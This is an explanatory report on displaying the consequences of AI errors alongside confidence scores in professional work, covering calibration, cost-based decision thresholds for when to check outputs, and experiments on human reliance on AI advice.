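# Showing the consequences of AI errors alongside model confidence in professional work

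## Confidence, consequence and reliance: the basic ideas

Many AI tools for professional work show, beside each result, the system's own estimate of the probability that the result is correct. A professional can use this figure to judge how likely the result is to be wrong, but not what would happen if it were. An interface that also shows the consequences of an error gives the professional both pieces of information when they decide whether to accept, check or reject the result. Researchers have studied confidence and consequences separately far more often than together, so most of the evidence about showing both is indirect.

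### One score, two parts

Suppose a factory 3D-prints replacement parts, and an AI tool compares a scan of each part with its design and marks it pass or fail. The tool passes two parts, each with 92% confidence. One is a cosmetic cover that hides wiring, and the other is a bracket that holds a motor above the factory floor.

The 92% is a confidence score, the system's stated probability that its output is correct. (Some tools give a level instead, such as high or low.) Its usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of outputs that prove correct. If the tool is well calibrated, about 92 of every 100 parts that it passes at this score are sound. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), on a statistical method for attaching dependable uncertainty to predictions, points out that people cannot measure a system's trustworthiness if its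 confidence is poorly calibrated or if it gives none. A tool can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for the parts that matter. Of 1,000 parts that pass at 92%, 80 should be flawed. If 54 of 900 covers and 26 of 100 brackets are flawed, the total is 80, as expected, but a bracket with that score has a 26% chance of being flawed.

Suppose, though, that the score is accurate for both parts, so that each has an 8% chance of a flaw. A flawed cover costs $50 to replace. A flawed bracket may drop the motor, causing an assumed $200,000 in wrecked machinery and lost production. The expected loss, meaning the probability of an error multiplied by the loss it would cause, is $4 for the cover and $16,000 for the bracket. If a proper inspection by an engineer costs $100 and always finds the flaw, inspecting the cover costs $96 more than the average loss it avoids, while inspecting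 the bracket avoids an average loss of $16,000 for the same price.

These figures are invented, and they put no price on an injury. But multiply or divide either loss by ten and both decisions stand.

The decision threshold is the probability at which the better action changes, here from checking to accepting. For the bracket, the ratio of the cost of a check to the cost of a failure puts the threshold at 99.95% confidence. The cover has no threshold, because a $100 check on a $50 part costs more than it could save at any score. A score of 92% is therefore far too low to accept the bracket unchecked and irrelevant to the decision about the cover, but nobody could work that out from the score alone. They would also need a consequence indicator, which is a display element that shows what would happen, and how bad it would be, if someone acted on a wrong AI output. For the bracket it might read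 "If wrong: motor may fall. No load test after this step."

### What goes into a consequence

The $200,000 combines several things that can vary separately. Severity is the size of the harm or loss if an error takes effect. Reversibility is how easily someone can undo the effects. A bad cover can be removed by undoing two screws, but a motor's fall can't be undone. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often people should confirm the steps of an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. In its office examples, booking the wrong flight leads to a rescheduling fee, sending an email to the wrong recipient can cause social harm, and permanently deleting a file is irreversible.

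The consequences of an error also depend on its reach, meaning the number of people or systems it affects. If the tool approves a flawed design rather than a single flawed print, every copy made from that design will have the flaw.

The expected loss also depends on the chance that a later step catches the error. Suppose every bracket goes through a load test that exposes 95% of the weak ones. The expected loss drops from $16,000 to $800, and the $100 check is still worth making. If the test exposes 99.9% of them, the expected loss drops to $16 and the check costs more than it saves. This reasoning fails when the later step repeats the earlier mistake. If the AI tool and the load test both take their figures from the same faulty drawing, a bad bracket will get through both.

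Spaceflight engineers already sort parts by the consequences of failure, with no AI involved. In its standard for 3D-printed hardware, NASA (2021) puts a part in Class A if its failure would create a catastrophic, critical or safety hazard, or if the programme has declared the part mission critical. Class C is for parts whose failure would have negligible consequences, and a part qualifies only if it meets all ten conditions on a checklist. Several conditions concern other hardware, requiring that the failure not eliminate a critical redundancy, cause debris or contamination problems, or alter the structural margins of other parts. A cosmetic cover that could break up and scatter fragments into a mechanism would probably not qualify, even if the cover itself is trivial. Parts that fit neither class are Class B.

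The amount of inspection NASA requires depends on the part's class. Class A parts must have their whole surface and volume inspected by quantitative methods. Class B parts must have the same coverage, but without quantitative proof that the method detects flaws. NASA does not require this coverage for Class C parts.

The standard also separates consequence from likelihood. The letter records the consequence of failure. For Class A and B parts, a number from 1 to 4 records how heavily the structure is loaded relative to its strength and how risky the part is to print. Five points on the printing questions make a part high risk, and a part gets all five if nobody can reliably inspect every surface and volume or give it an adequate load test. NASA thus treats a flaw that no later step would catch as serious in itself. ISO/ASTM (2024) set out a similar scheme for aviation parts, with four classes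 ranging from parts whose failure can directly affect safe flight and landing to those whose failure has no effect on operation.

### The seriousness of a case and the cost of an error about it

A consequence indicator should rate the possible error, not the part it concerns. Labelling the bracket "critical" and the cover "minor" describes only the parts, and an error about a critical part can be harmless. If the tool also reads the colour code on each bracket and misreads one, someone can correct the mistake in five minutes with a paint pen. Similarly, in medicine, a gravely ill patient whose two possible diagnoses call for the same drug suffers little harm if the AI picks the wrong one. An error may be much more harmful to a patient who feels fine and goes home because the AI wrongly marked a growth as benign.

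The consequences of an AI error depend on the particular output and what someone does because of it. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter in Google's guidebook for designers of AI products, gives the example of an arrival time from a navigation app. A user on a daily commute hardly needs to know how the app calculated the time, but a user on the way to catch a flight may need to cross-check it. For the flight, the guide suggests a prompt about the app's limits, such as that its traffic data refreshes only once an hour. This is design advice, and the example is not based on an experiment.

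Wrongly accepting an output also costs something different from wrongly rejecting one. Over-reliance is accepting wrong outputs. Under-reliance is rejecting right ones, or needlessly redoing them. For the bracket the possibilities look like this:

| Tool's output | Actual bracket | Engineer accepts the output | Engineer rejects the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Sound | Sound bracket goes into service | Wasted inspection or reprint (under-reliance) |
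| Pass | Flawed | Flawed bracket goes into service (over-reliance) | Flawed bracket stays out |
| Fail | Flawed | Flawed bracket stays out | Flawed bracket goes into service (under-reliance) |
| Fail | Sound | Wasted reprint (over-reliance) | Sound bracket goes into service |

The motor can fall whether the engineer accepts a wrong output or overrides a correct one. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) expresses the common view that these two errors "carry unequal consequences" and that designers should guard against over-reliance first. A health worker who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer may give the wrong dose, whereas one who ignores a right answer falls back on training and colleagues. This argument holds where the fallback is safe, but not for an engineer who overrules a correct "fail" and installs the bracket anyway. A consequence indicator, by definition,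 covers only the consequences of acting on a wrong output, so someone about to override the tool would also need to see the consequences of rejecting a correct one.

### Trust, reliance and discrimination

Reliance means acting on the AI's output, as distinct from saying one trusts it. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trust, in their account, is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour that trust influences but does not determine, because workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect it. An engineer may say in a survey that she distrusts the tool and still approve every part because her shift is ending. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same distinction for AI advice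 and argue that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

In the older literature, Lee and See use "misuse" and "disuse" roughly to mean over-reliance and under-reliance. They also use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. This differs from the calibration of a score, because a person can trust a perfectly calibrated score far too much.

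Discrimination is how well a user's choices separate right outputs from wrong ones. It differs from general caution and from general compliance. An engineer who accepts every part that the tool passes at 92% confidence will be right 92 times in 100 without having told good parts from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), on AI advice broken down by type of data, likewise distinguishes between following the AI more often and telling its correct advice from its incorrect advice. The interfaces in that study varied the detail of the advice and its explanation, not information about consequences.

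The distinction matters because a consequence indicator contains no information about whether the output is correct. A red warning beside the bracket can prompt an engineer to inspect it, and the inspection can help her tell whether it is good. But the warning can also make her reject more brackets, whether or not they are good.

If the scores are well calibrated, about 92 of every 100 warnings on brackets that passed at 92% confidence will send an engineer to check a bracket with nothing wrong with it. A display that warns on severity alone therefore seems likely to cause alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many that needed no action.

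### Where the idea comes from

Combining likelihood with severity is standard practice in engineering risk analysis and long predates current AI tools. The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882A* (1977), defined hazard probability and hazard severity separately. The same tradition includes failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each component can fail and what follows from each. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US standards agency, applies the idea to AI, treating risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences.

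The other source is human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. An analyst calculates the expected value of each option from how often the person or machine misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how likely a failure is, and the losses from wrong decisions and the gains from right ones, then chooses the option with the higher value. This is close to the arithmetic of the cover and the bracket, but Sheridan and Parasuraman applied it to the design of a system, while a consequence indicator leaves some of it to the user in each case.

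Lee and See focus on the operator. In their model, perceived risk is one of the attitudes that combine with trust to form an intention to rely on automation. They also report a more forgiving explanation of why people rarely check reliable machines, which is that operators may be weighing the effort of monitoring against the probability of a failure. Their best-known recommendation is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and most of the accompanying advice concerns how well the automation performs. Designers should show its past record, reveal how it works and make plain which situations it handles badly. The interfaces discussed in this report also show the consequences of a particular failure, which Lee and See do not include in their list of things to display.

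### What the design is meant to achieve

Showing consequences alongside confidence is meant to direct checking to where errors would do the most damage. *When Should Users Check?* argues that human oversight is expensive, so people can't apply it evenly to every small action. Google PAIR advises prompting users to check when confidence is low and the stakes are high. Success therefore means that users check the right things, not that they trust the tool more or become more cautious about it. Suppose an engineer has time to inspect ten of 100 parts, 90 covers and 10 brackets, all of which the tool passed at 92% confidence. The expected loss is $160,360, of which the brackets account for $160,000. If she sees only the confidence scores, she can't tell which parts to prioritize, and inspecting ten at random will remove about $16,000 of the expected loss on average. If she also sees the consequences,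 she will inspect the ten brackets and remove $160,000.

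## What a confidence score does to users' decisions, and what it leaves out

An engineer who sees "Pass, 92% confidence" beside a bracket has to read the score correctly, weigh it against her own certainty about the bracket, and then accept, check or reject the result. The experiments in this section tested how people do this when a display shows confidence or uncertainty but not the consequences of an error, so they don't measure the effect of showing both.

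### From the score to the decision

The engineer might start by misunderstanding the score. She could think 92% means that the bracket has 92% of its intended strength, or that the tool is right about 92% of parts in general, when the score refers only to this one result.

A user who reads the confidence score correctly still weighs it against her own opinion. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. Participants chose an answer, rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5, and then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. When the two answers conflicted, each extra point of confidence in their own answer was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's.

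That is reasonable if people feel surer when they are right, but certainty also changes for other reasons. In the same experiment, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but left average confidence almost unchanged. Adding an explanation then raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not improve accuracy. When an AI offers an answer, even a wrong one, people also become less willing to admit that they don't know, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026).

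Users' stated willingness to rely on an AI also only partly predicts how far they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between the two was 0.425, so stated willingness accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less willingness to rely on the AI. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

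In most of the experiments below, participants could not make such a check and could only keep their own answer or take the AI's. The results therefore show a good deal about when people accept or reject an AI's answer, but little about how an engineer with time for ten inspections would choose what to inspect.

The usual way of measuring reliance also misses errors that the person and the AI share. Researchers often ask people for an answer, show them the AI's, and count how many switch. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where the first answer differs from the AI's, and counts switching to a wrong answer as over-reliance and refusing to switch to a right one as under-reliance. If the engineer and the tool both passed the same bad bracket, this method would not count the error.

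### Scores shift reliance more easily than they improve accuracy

*Effect of confidence and explanation on accuracy and trust calibration in AI-assisted decision making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants were more likely to accept an AI's recommendation when its confidence score was above 80%, and more sceptical when the score was below 60%. The quality of their decisions did not improve. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) attributes this to overlapping weaknesses, since people also found the AI's low-confidence cases hard. A low score is a cue for the engineer to use her own judgement, which helps only if her judgement on that part is better than the tool's.

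Later experiments have confirmed that confidence scores change how much users rely on AI. They have also found that scores can improve accuracy under some conditions, and have shown more clearly what happens when a score is high but the answer is wrong.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 online participants to predict whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, using details such as age, education and working hours. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 more for a bonus of up to $4, and learned after every decision whether it was right. One group worked alone. The other four saw predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time, and each group got different information about the AI's performance. One saw the AI's confidence in each prediction. Another saw how often the AI had been right about similar people, a figure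 from a second, simpler model trained on the AI's mistakes.

The researchers also chose which of the AI's errors to include. In half of them the displayed figure was suitably low, and in the other half it was misleadingly high. The table gives the share of correct decisions and, compared with the group that saw predictions alone, the odds of following the AI's advice. (Odds here are the number of times people follow advice for each time they don't.)

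| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Odds of following right advice | Odds of following wrong advice, figure misleadingly high | Odds of following wrong advice, figure suitably low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and "correct 80% of the time" | 79.6% | 1.3 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.61 |
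| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.55 |

The groups that saw a figure for each case did significantly better than people working alone, while an overall accuracy rate made no significant difference. However, those working alone took part in a separate batch, and the accuracy analysis did not directly compare the score with plain advice.

The last two columns help explain the gain. Participants followed wrong advice less when the score was low and more when it was high, and across all the AI's errors the two effects roughly cancelled out. They made better decisions mainly because they accepted more of the right advice. This improvement is less useful to an engineer worried about the one bad bracket among many good ones.

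The same team has since retold the study for physicians, although the participants were not physicians. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) describes the figure for similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original data do not support this. In that situation, the figure made people more likely to follow the AI than if they had seen the prediction alone. The increase was smaller than with a confidence score, but not significantly so. The figure was unlikely to help, because the researchers had picked cases in which it was above 80% whenever the confidence score was.

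Feedback may have mattered in this experiment as well. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* summarizes Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), who found that an AI's stated confidence affects whether people believe it is correct, but that the accuracy they observe has a stronger effect on whether they accept its answers. Behzad's participants saw whether the AI was right 50 times in about 15 minutes. An engineer may learn that a bracket was bad only when it breaks, and may never learn that one she reprinted was good.

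The benefit also depends on the task. In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 people ten visual puzzles each, four of which the AI got wrong. People working alone got 24.6% right. The groups that saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or probabilities for each option, got between 53.5% and 60.5% right. The group that saw probabilities scored highest, but the differences between the four kinds of help were not significant.

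The researchers also measured how often participants rejected a wrong AI answer and found the right one. Participants shown probabilities did so 37.5% of the time, and those shown written explanations did so 16.2% of the time, but the difference across the four groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.055). Each group had only 20 people, and different AI models supplied the answers in different groups.

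In the third experiment, 80 people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, and those who also saw probabilities got 47.0%. Both groups would have done better by accepting every AI answer. Participants who saw an explanation written by the AI got 72.5%, significantly more than any other group. This may be because readers can follow a verbal argument and spot the faulty step, whereas a probability contains no reasoning to check. Participants who saw explanations still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

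People in the puzzle experiment seem to have left useful information in the scores unused. Cohen and colleagues took the responses of the group that saw probabilities and replaced a participant's answer with the AI's whenever the gap between the AI's two most probable answers was large enough. This raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The researchers devised this rule afterwards and did not test it on a new group, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

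### When the score is wrong

A user who interprets a confidence score correctly and follows it sensibly will still make bad decisions if the score is miscalibrated. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) examined a released model on simulated workflows that included releasing payments and containing security breaches, and found that its confidence signal was miscalibrated as shipped. Even after recalibration, a system that accepted the model's confident outputs and passed the rest on missed its error target and accepted some high-confidence errors about security. The test involved no users, but a user who trusted those scores would have had no reason to check the outputs.

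In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) studied how such scores affect people's decisions. They gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their own. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten puzzles. The label fitted the answer on eight puzzles, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one, and medium on five.

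Users' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between their first and final answers when the label was correct, and by 2 points when it was reversed. These misleading labels led users to abandon right answers for the AI's wrong ones more often, raising the researchers' index of this mistake from 0.14 to 0.46. Users also kept wrong answers more often when the AI's were right, and the index for that mistake rose from 0.54 to 6.29.

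A designer should not expect recalibration to bring an 18-point improvement. The fitting labels separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly and the misleading ones reversed them, while most real scores fall somewhere in between. Even a well-calibrated tool will sometimes be confident and wrong. The two sets of puzzles also differed, and everyone saw them in the same order, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. No group saw advice without a label, so the experiment can't show whether having labels is better than having none.

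Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the labels were off, but a simpler explanation is that they just followed the labels. A wrong answer with a fitting label is, by construction, a wrong answer with low confidence, so following the labels would have produced the same pattern. Participants' usefulness ratings also fit this explanation. On a four-point scale, they rated high-confidence advice 2.48 on average and low-confidence advice 1.87, a larger gap than the one between advice with fitting labels (2.21) and misleading labels (2.09). A company that asked its engineers which display they found most useful might therefore end up with the one that expressed the most confidence.

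Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) complicate the case for calibration. They found that making an AI appear more confident than it is can sometimes improve people's accuracy, because people interpret probabilities imperfectly. Fregosi and colleagues reply that this could make both kinds of mistake worse in demanding or high-stakes work. Inflating the score also distorts any consequences shown alongside it. If a designer raises the bracket's score from 92% to 97%, the apparent expected loss falls from $16,000 to $6,000, and anyone who weighs the cost of a check against that loss will be using a false figure.

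*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports that participants who saw the AI's original scores got better at judging their own chances of being right. A standard measure of their calibration error fell from 0.063 in the first phase of the experiment to 0.041 in the third. It did not improve among those who saw recalibrated scores or broad categories. This is a weak argument for leaving a tool's scores uncorrected, because the measure covers people's own confidence, not whether they caught the AI's mistakes, though it suggests that correcting the scores may have side effects on users.

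Fixing a miscalibrated score requires comparing it with outcomes, correcting it, and repeating the comparison on the kind of work the tool does. Adding a warning about falling motors would not correct the percentage on the screen.

### When users misread the score

Accurate information about uncertainty can also fail because people don't understand it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a planning tool with 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers who draw up shifts. The tool forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. One version showed the forecast as a single line, and another added a shaded band for the 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The band shows the spread of a forecast, whereas a confidence score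 gives the probability that an answer is correct.

Staff were good at naming the days that needed a change of plan, and the uncertainty band made almost no difference. On a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed days and wrongly named ones, they averaged 0.96 without the band and 0.94 with it. They were much worse at reading the band itself. They averaged 0.38 when asked on which days the forecast of care demand was least uncertain, although an information button explained that a wider band meant more uncertainty.

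The band also made staff less sure of their decisions. Their confidence averaged 5.00 out of 7 without it and 3.94 with it, a significant drop. A third version added a comparison of the previous month's forecasts with what had happened, and confidence averaged 4.44, not significantly different from either of the others. (Everyone saw that version last, so practice may have played a part.)

Lower confidence may be justified, since forecasts of sick leave a month ahead are uncertain and planners may have been too sure before. But if staff can't tell which days are uncertain, they can't be more cautious about those days in particular. The result seems to show more general caution rather than a better ability to tell uncertain days from the rest. The study had only 16 participants, and the researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks, so the result is best taken as a warning about this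 format.

Expressing uncertainty in words can have a similar effect. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes work by Kim and colleagues in which hedged answers reduced users' confidence and made them accept fewer answers, without making the users more accurate.

Other formats may work better. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) studied several ways of presenting uncertainty in skin-cancer screening. According to Rollwagen and colleagues, expressing uncertainty as a frequency helped people adjust their reliance and made them less inclined to favour advice that confirmed their first opinion. For the bracket, this might mean "8 in 100 parts with this score are flawed" instead of "92%". Participants still over-relied on the AI. They got 53% of cases right alone and 67% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. When the AI was wrong,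 they did worse than they had without it.

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose replacing a fine-grained AI signal with a few levels and choosing the boundaries to offset people's known biases. With broad levels, users don't have to interpret exact percentages, which is why Fregosi and colleagues used labels in their experiment. They point out that some studies have treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium.

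Choosing the boundaries between labels is difficult. A "high" label that starts at 90% would group the few brackets above the 99.95% threshold with many that need inspection, and it would be irrelevant to the covers. Whoever sets the boundary needs to know the consequences of an error, and a single boundary can't suit both parts.

### What a perfect score leaves out

Even if the tool's scores are perfectly calibrated and the engineer understands them, they don't show that an error on the bracket would be more serious than one on the cover. If she knows this from experience, an indicator would add little. If she doesn't, she needs information about the consequences of an error. Of the three problems, this is the only one a consequence indicator can address.

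A model's confidence may be a poor guide to the consequences of its errors, because its mistakes aren't necessarily smaller when it is more confident. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) provides limited evidence of this, from a test without human users. On one grading dataset, the correlation between a model's confidence and the distance of its grade from the correct one was −0.03 over 1,548 judgements, which is practically zero. Confidence on that dataset also failed to predict whether a grade was wrong, which is its usual purpose, though it did so fairly well on another set of judgements. Even a grade that is far from the correct one doesn't necessarily have serious consequences.

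The main results of the experiments on users also leave out the cost of errors, because they count every wrong answer equally. That is fair for logic puzzles, but it could mislead someone choosing a display for a factory. Imagine two engineers who each review 90 covers and 10 brackets. The first engineer's only mistakes are letting through four flawed covers, so she is right 96% of the time and her errors cost $200. The second engineer's only mistake is letting through one flawed bracket, so she is right 99% of the time, but her error costs $200,000.

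## How the cost of an error sets the point at which to check

One flawed bracket costs as much as 4,000 flawed covers, so an engineer should be willing to accept a cover at a much lower confidence score than a bracket. Decision theory gives formulas for how much lower. The work in this section is derivations and computer simulations, and none of it tested how people decide when shown both confidence and consequences.

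### Choosing between two actions

Suppose a security tool estimates that an alert has probability q of being a real attack, and an analyst must either escalate the alert or close it. Escalating a harmless alert is a false positive, which costs C_FP in wasted work. Closing a real attack is a false negative, which costs C_FN in damage. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected loss from escalating is (1 − q) × C_FP and the expected loss from closing is q × C_FN. The two are equal when q is

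t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Above this threshold the analyst should escalate, and below it she should close the alert.

When a missed attack and a false alarm cost the same, the threshold for escalating an alert is 50%. If a missed attack costs ten times as much, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9.1%, and the analyst should escalate many alerts that are probably harmless. If a false positive instead costs four times as much as a false negative, the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) puts the threshold at 80%.

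Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this threshold for machine learning. Multiplying every cost by the same number does not change the threshold, so a company needs to know only the ratio of the two costs, not their dollar amounts. The costs need not be monetary, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as examples.

The threshold can also vary by case. In Elkan's example of card payments, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the full amount by approving a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount by approving a legitimate one. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds 15.5%, and a $5,000 payment when it exceeds 2.3%.

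### Choosing whether to check

An engineer who sees that the tool has passed a part can also inspect it before deciding. Let p be the probability that the output is correct, L the loss if she accepts a wrong one, c the cost of checking, and d the chance that a check finds an error that is there. If she accepts without checking, her expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If she checks, she pays c, and she still loses L whenever the output is wrong and the check misses the error, so her expected loss is c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Checking is therefore the better choice when

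(1 − p) × L × d > c

The left side is the average loss that a check avoids. Put another way, she should check when the chance of an error exceeds c / (L × d). The rule assumes that finding an error prevents the whole loss and that checking never leads her to reject a sound part.

Suppose the factory also prints pump housings and door latches. Inspecting either part costs $200 and catches any flaw, so c is 200 and d is 1.

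| | Pump housing | Door latch |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if a flawed part goes into service | $100,000 | $500 |
| Check when the chance of a flaw exceeds | 0.2% | 40% |
| Accept unchecked when the score is above | 99.8% | 60% |
| Average loss that a check avoids at a score of 92% | $8,000 | $40 |

At 92% confidence, the engineer should inspect the housing and accept the latch.

Unlike t*, this threshold has no sum in the denominator, because the engineer pays for the check even when it finds a flaw. The two formulas still give the same result. Inspecting a sound housing wastes $200. Accepting a flawed one costs $100,000, which is $99,800 more than the check would have cost, so t* is 200 / (200 + 99,800), or 0.2%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) applies the same rule to AI answers that a person could review before release. An answer with a 30% chance of being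 faulty should go to a reviewer if the review costs 20% of the potential loss, but not if it costs 40%.

Baudin (2017) describes a similar rule for factories, which the quality expert W. E. Deming proposed in 1986. Under Deming's rule, a factory should switch from inspecting nothing to inspecting everything when the average defect rate of incoming goods passes a threshold. With confidence scores, a factory can decide part by part, provided the scores separate good parts from bad.

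The threshold for checking depends as much on the quality of the check as on its price. If the inspection finds only half of the flaws, both thresholds double, to 0.4% for the housing and 80% for the latch. If it finds 40% or fewer, inspecting a latch is never worth $200.

A check is also useless if its result can't change what anyone does. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give the example of an exercise test that leaves the probability of disease at 98% if the result is abnormal and 76% if it is normal. If a doctor would treat the patient at either probability, there is no reason to run the test. Likewise, inspecting the housing is pointless if the engineer will install it whatever the result.

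Treating d as fixed is a simplification. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that medical threshold models recommend too little testing when they assume that a test has fixed accuracy. Many tests give a graded result, and the best cutoff between positive and negative depends on how likely the disease was before the test. An engineer may likewise be able to examine a part more closely if she already suspects it, which would make checking more valuable than the formula suggests.

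### How accurate the score has to be

A small error in the confidence score can reverse the decision about the housing. Suppose the tool passes a housing with 99.9% confidence. The expected loss appears to be $100, half the price of a check, so the engineer accepts the housing. If only 99% of the housings with that score are sound, the expected loss is actually $1,000 and she should have checked. Because of this 0.9-percentage-point error, each such decision costs $800 more on average than checking would have. For a latch, the same error raises the expected loss from $0.50 to $5, and she is right to accept it either way.

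Tammet and colleagues note that an error in a probability does harm only when it changes the action. In one of their simulations, two AI models each estimated the chance that an answer was faulty. Averaging the estimates was the wrong way to combine them. It did no harm when a review cost half the potential loss, but it raised the avoidable expense by about 10% when a review cost a fifth of that loss.

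Calibration good enough for the latch may therefore be useless for the housing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, built a program that decides whether an AI agent should re-check a stored fact, such as a delivery address, before acting on it. They recalibrated the agent's confidence in these facts, which cut its average calibration error from 31.9 to 8.2 percentage points. The remaining error is still about 40 times the housing's threshold of 0.2%.

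Showing that a score near 100% is accurate also takes a lot of data. If 1% of housings are flawed, a batch of 100 will contain no flawed ones about 37% of the time, so a clean batch proves little. The factory would need about 1,500 housings in a row without a flaw to be 95% sure that the flaw rate is below 0.2%. Few companies will have that many checked results for a single kind of expensive part.

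*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that calibrated scores let a classifier's users adjust the threshold when costs change. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out that if the scores are overconfident, a threshold that is correct in theory doesn't guarantee the intended error rate.

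### A simulation of security alerts

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) simulates the choice between escalating and closing alerts in a security operations centre (SOC). It treats records of network traffic from a public dataset as alerts and uses two standard classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest, to estimate the probability that each alert is an attack. It weights a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm, which sets the escalation threshold t* at 0.0909.

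The simulation compared three rules, each meant to represent a different interface. The baseline rule escalated an alert if the classifier's raw score was at least 0.5. The "misaligned" rule required a raw score of at least 0.7, to represent analysts who trust confidence scores too much and escalate only when the score is high. The "aligned" rule escalated an alert if its calibrated score was at least 0.0909. In the table, the cost is ten points for each missed attack and one for each false alarm.

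| Classifier | Rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

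The aligned rule cut the cost to about a sixth of the baseline's with the logistic regression and a fifteenth with the random forest. It missed far fewer attacks but raised about 57% more false alarms with the logistic regression and about 50% more with the random forest.

No people took part, so the results are only about cut-offs, not interfaces. Analysts might ignore a recommendation to escalate an alert with a 10% chance of being an attack, especially after thousands of false alarms. The proposed interface would show them calibrated confidence, a level of uncertainty and a recommendation that already takes the costs into account, but it wouldn't show the consequences of an error.

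The simulation doesn't isolate the effect of calibration either, because the aligned rule changed the scores and the cut-off together. Both calibration methods keep the alerts in the same order, so a low enough cut-off on the raw scores would have escalated the same alerts. Calibration can help a designer choose that cut-off without trying many. Testing the 0.0909 cut-off on raw scores would have shown how much calibration helped, but Chowdhury and Tanvir did not do this.

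The aligned rule included a safeguard that could never change a decision. It escalated any alert with a calibrated probability between 0.45 and 0.55, on the grounds that the classifier was unsure, but the rule already escalated every alert above 0.0909. Chowdhury and Tanvir nevertheless credit the safeguard with some of the improvement.

They also describe the misaligned rule as worse than the baseline, but this is true only for the logistic regression. With the random forest, the misaligned rule cost about 1% less than the baseline because the 4,353 false alarms it avoided outweighed the 109 additional attacks it missed. They report, without giving figures, that the aligned rule still had the lowest cost at cost ratios between 5 to 1 and 20 to 1. They plan a study with 40 students and security practitioners.

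### Telling the model what an error costs

Designers may still need to set a threshold for holding back doubtful answers, because language models can fail to hold them back when told how serious a mistake is. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer and gain one point for a right one. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every question.

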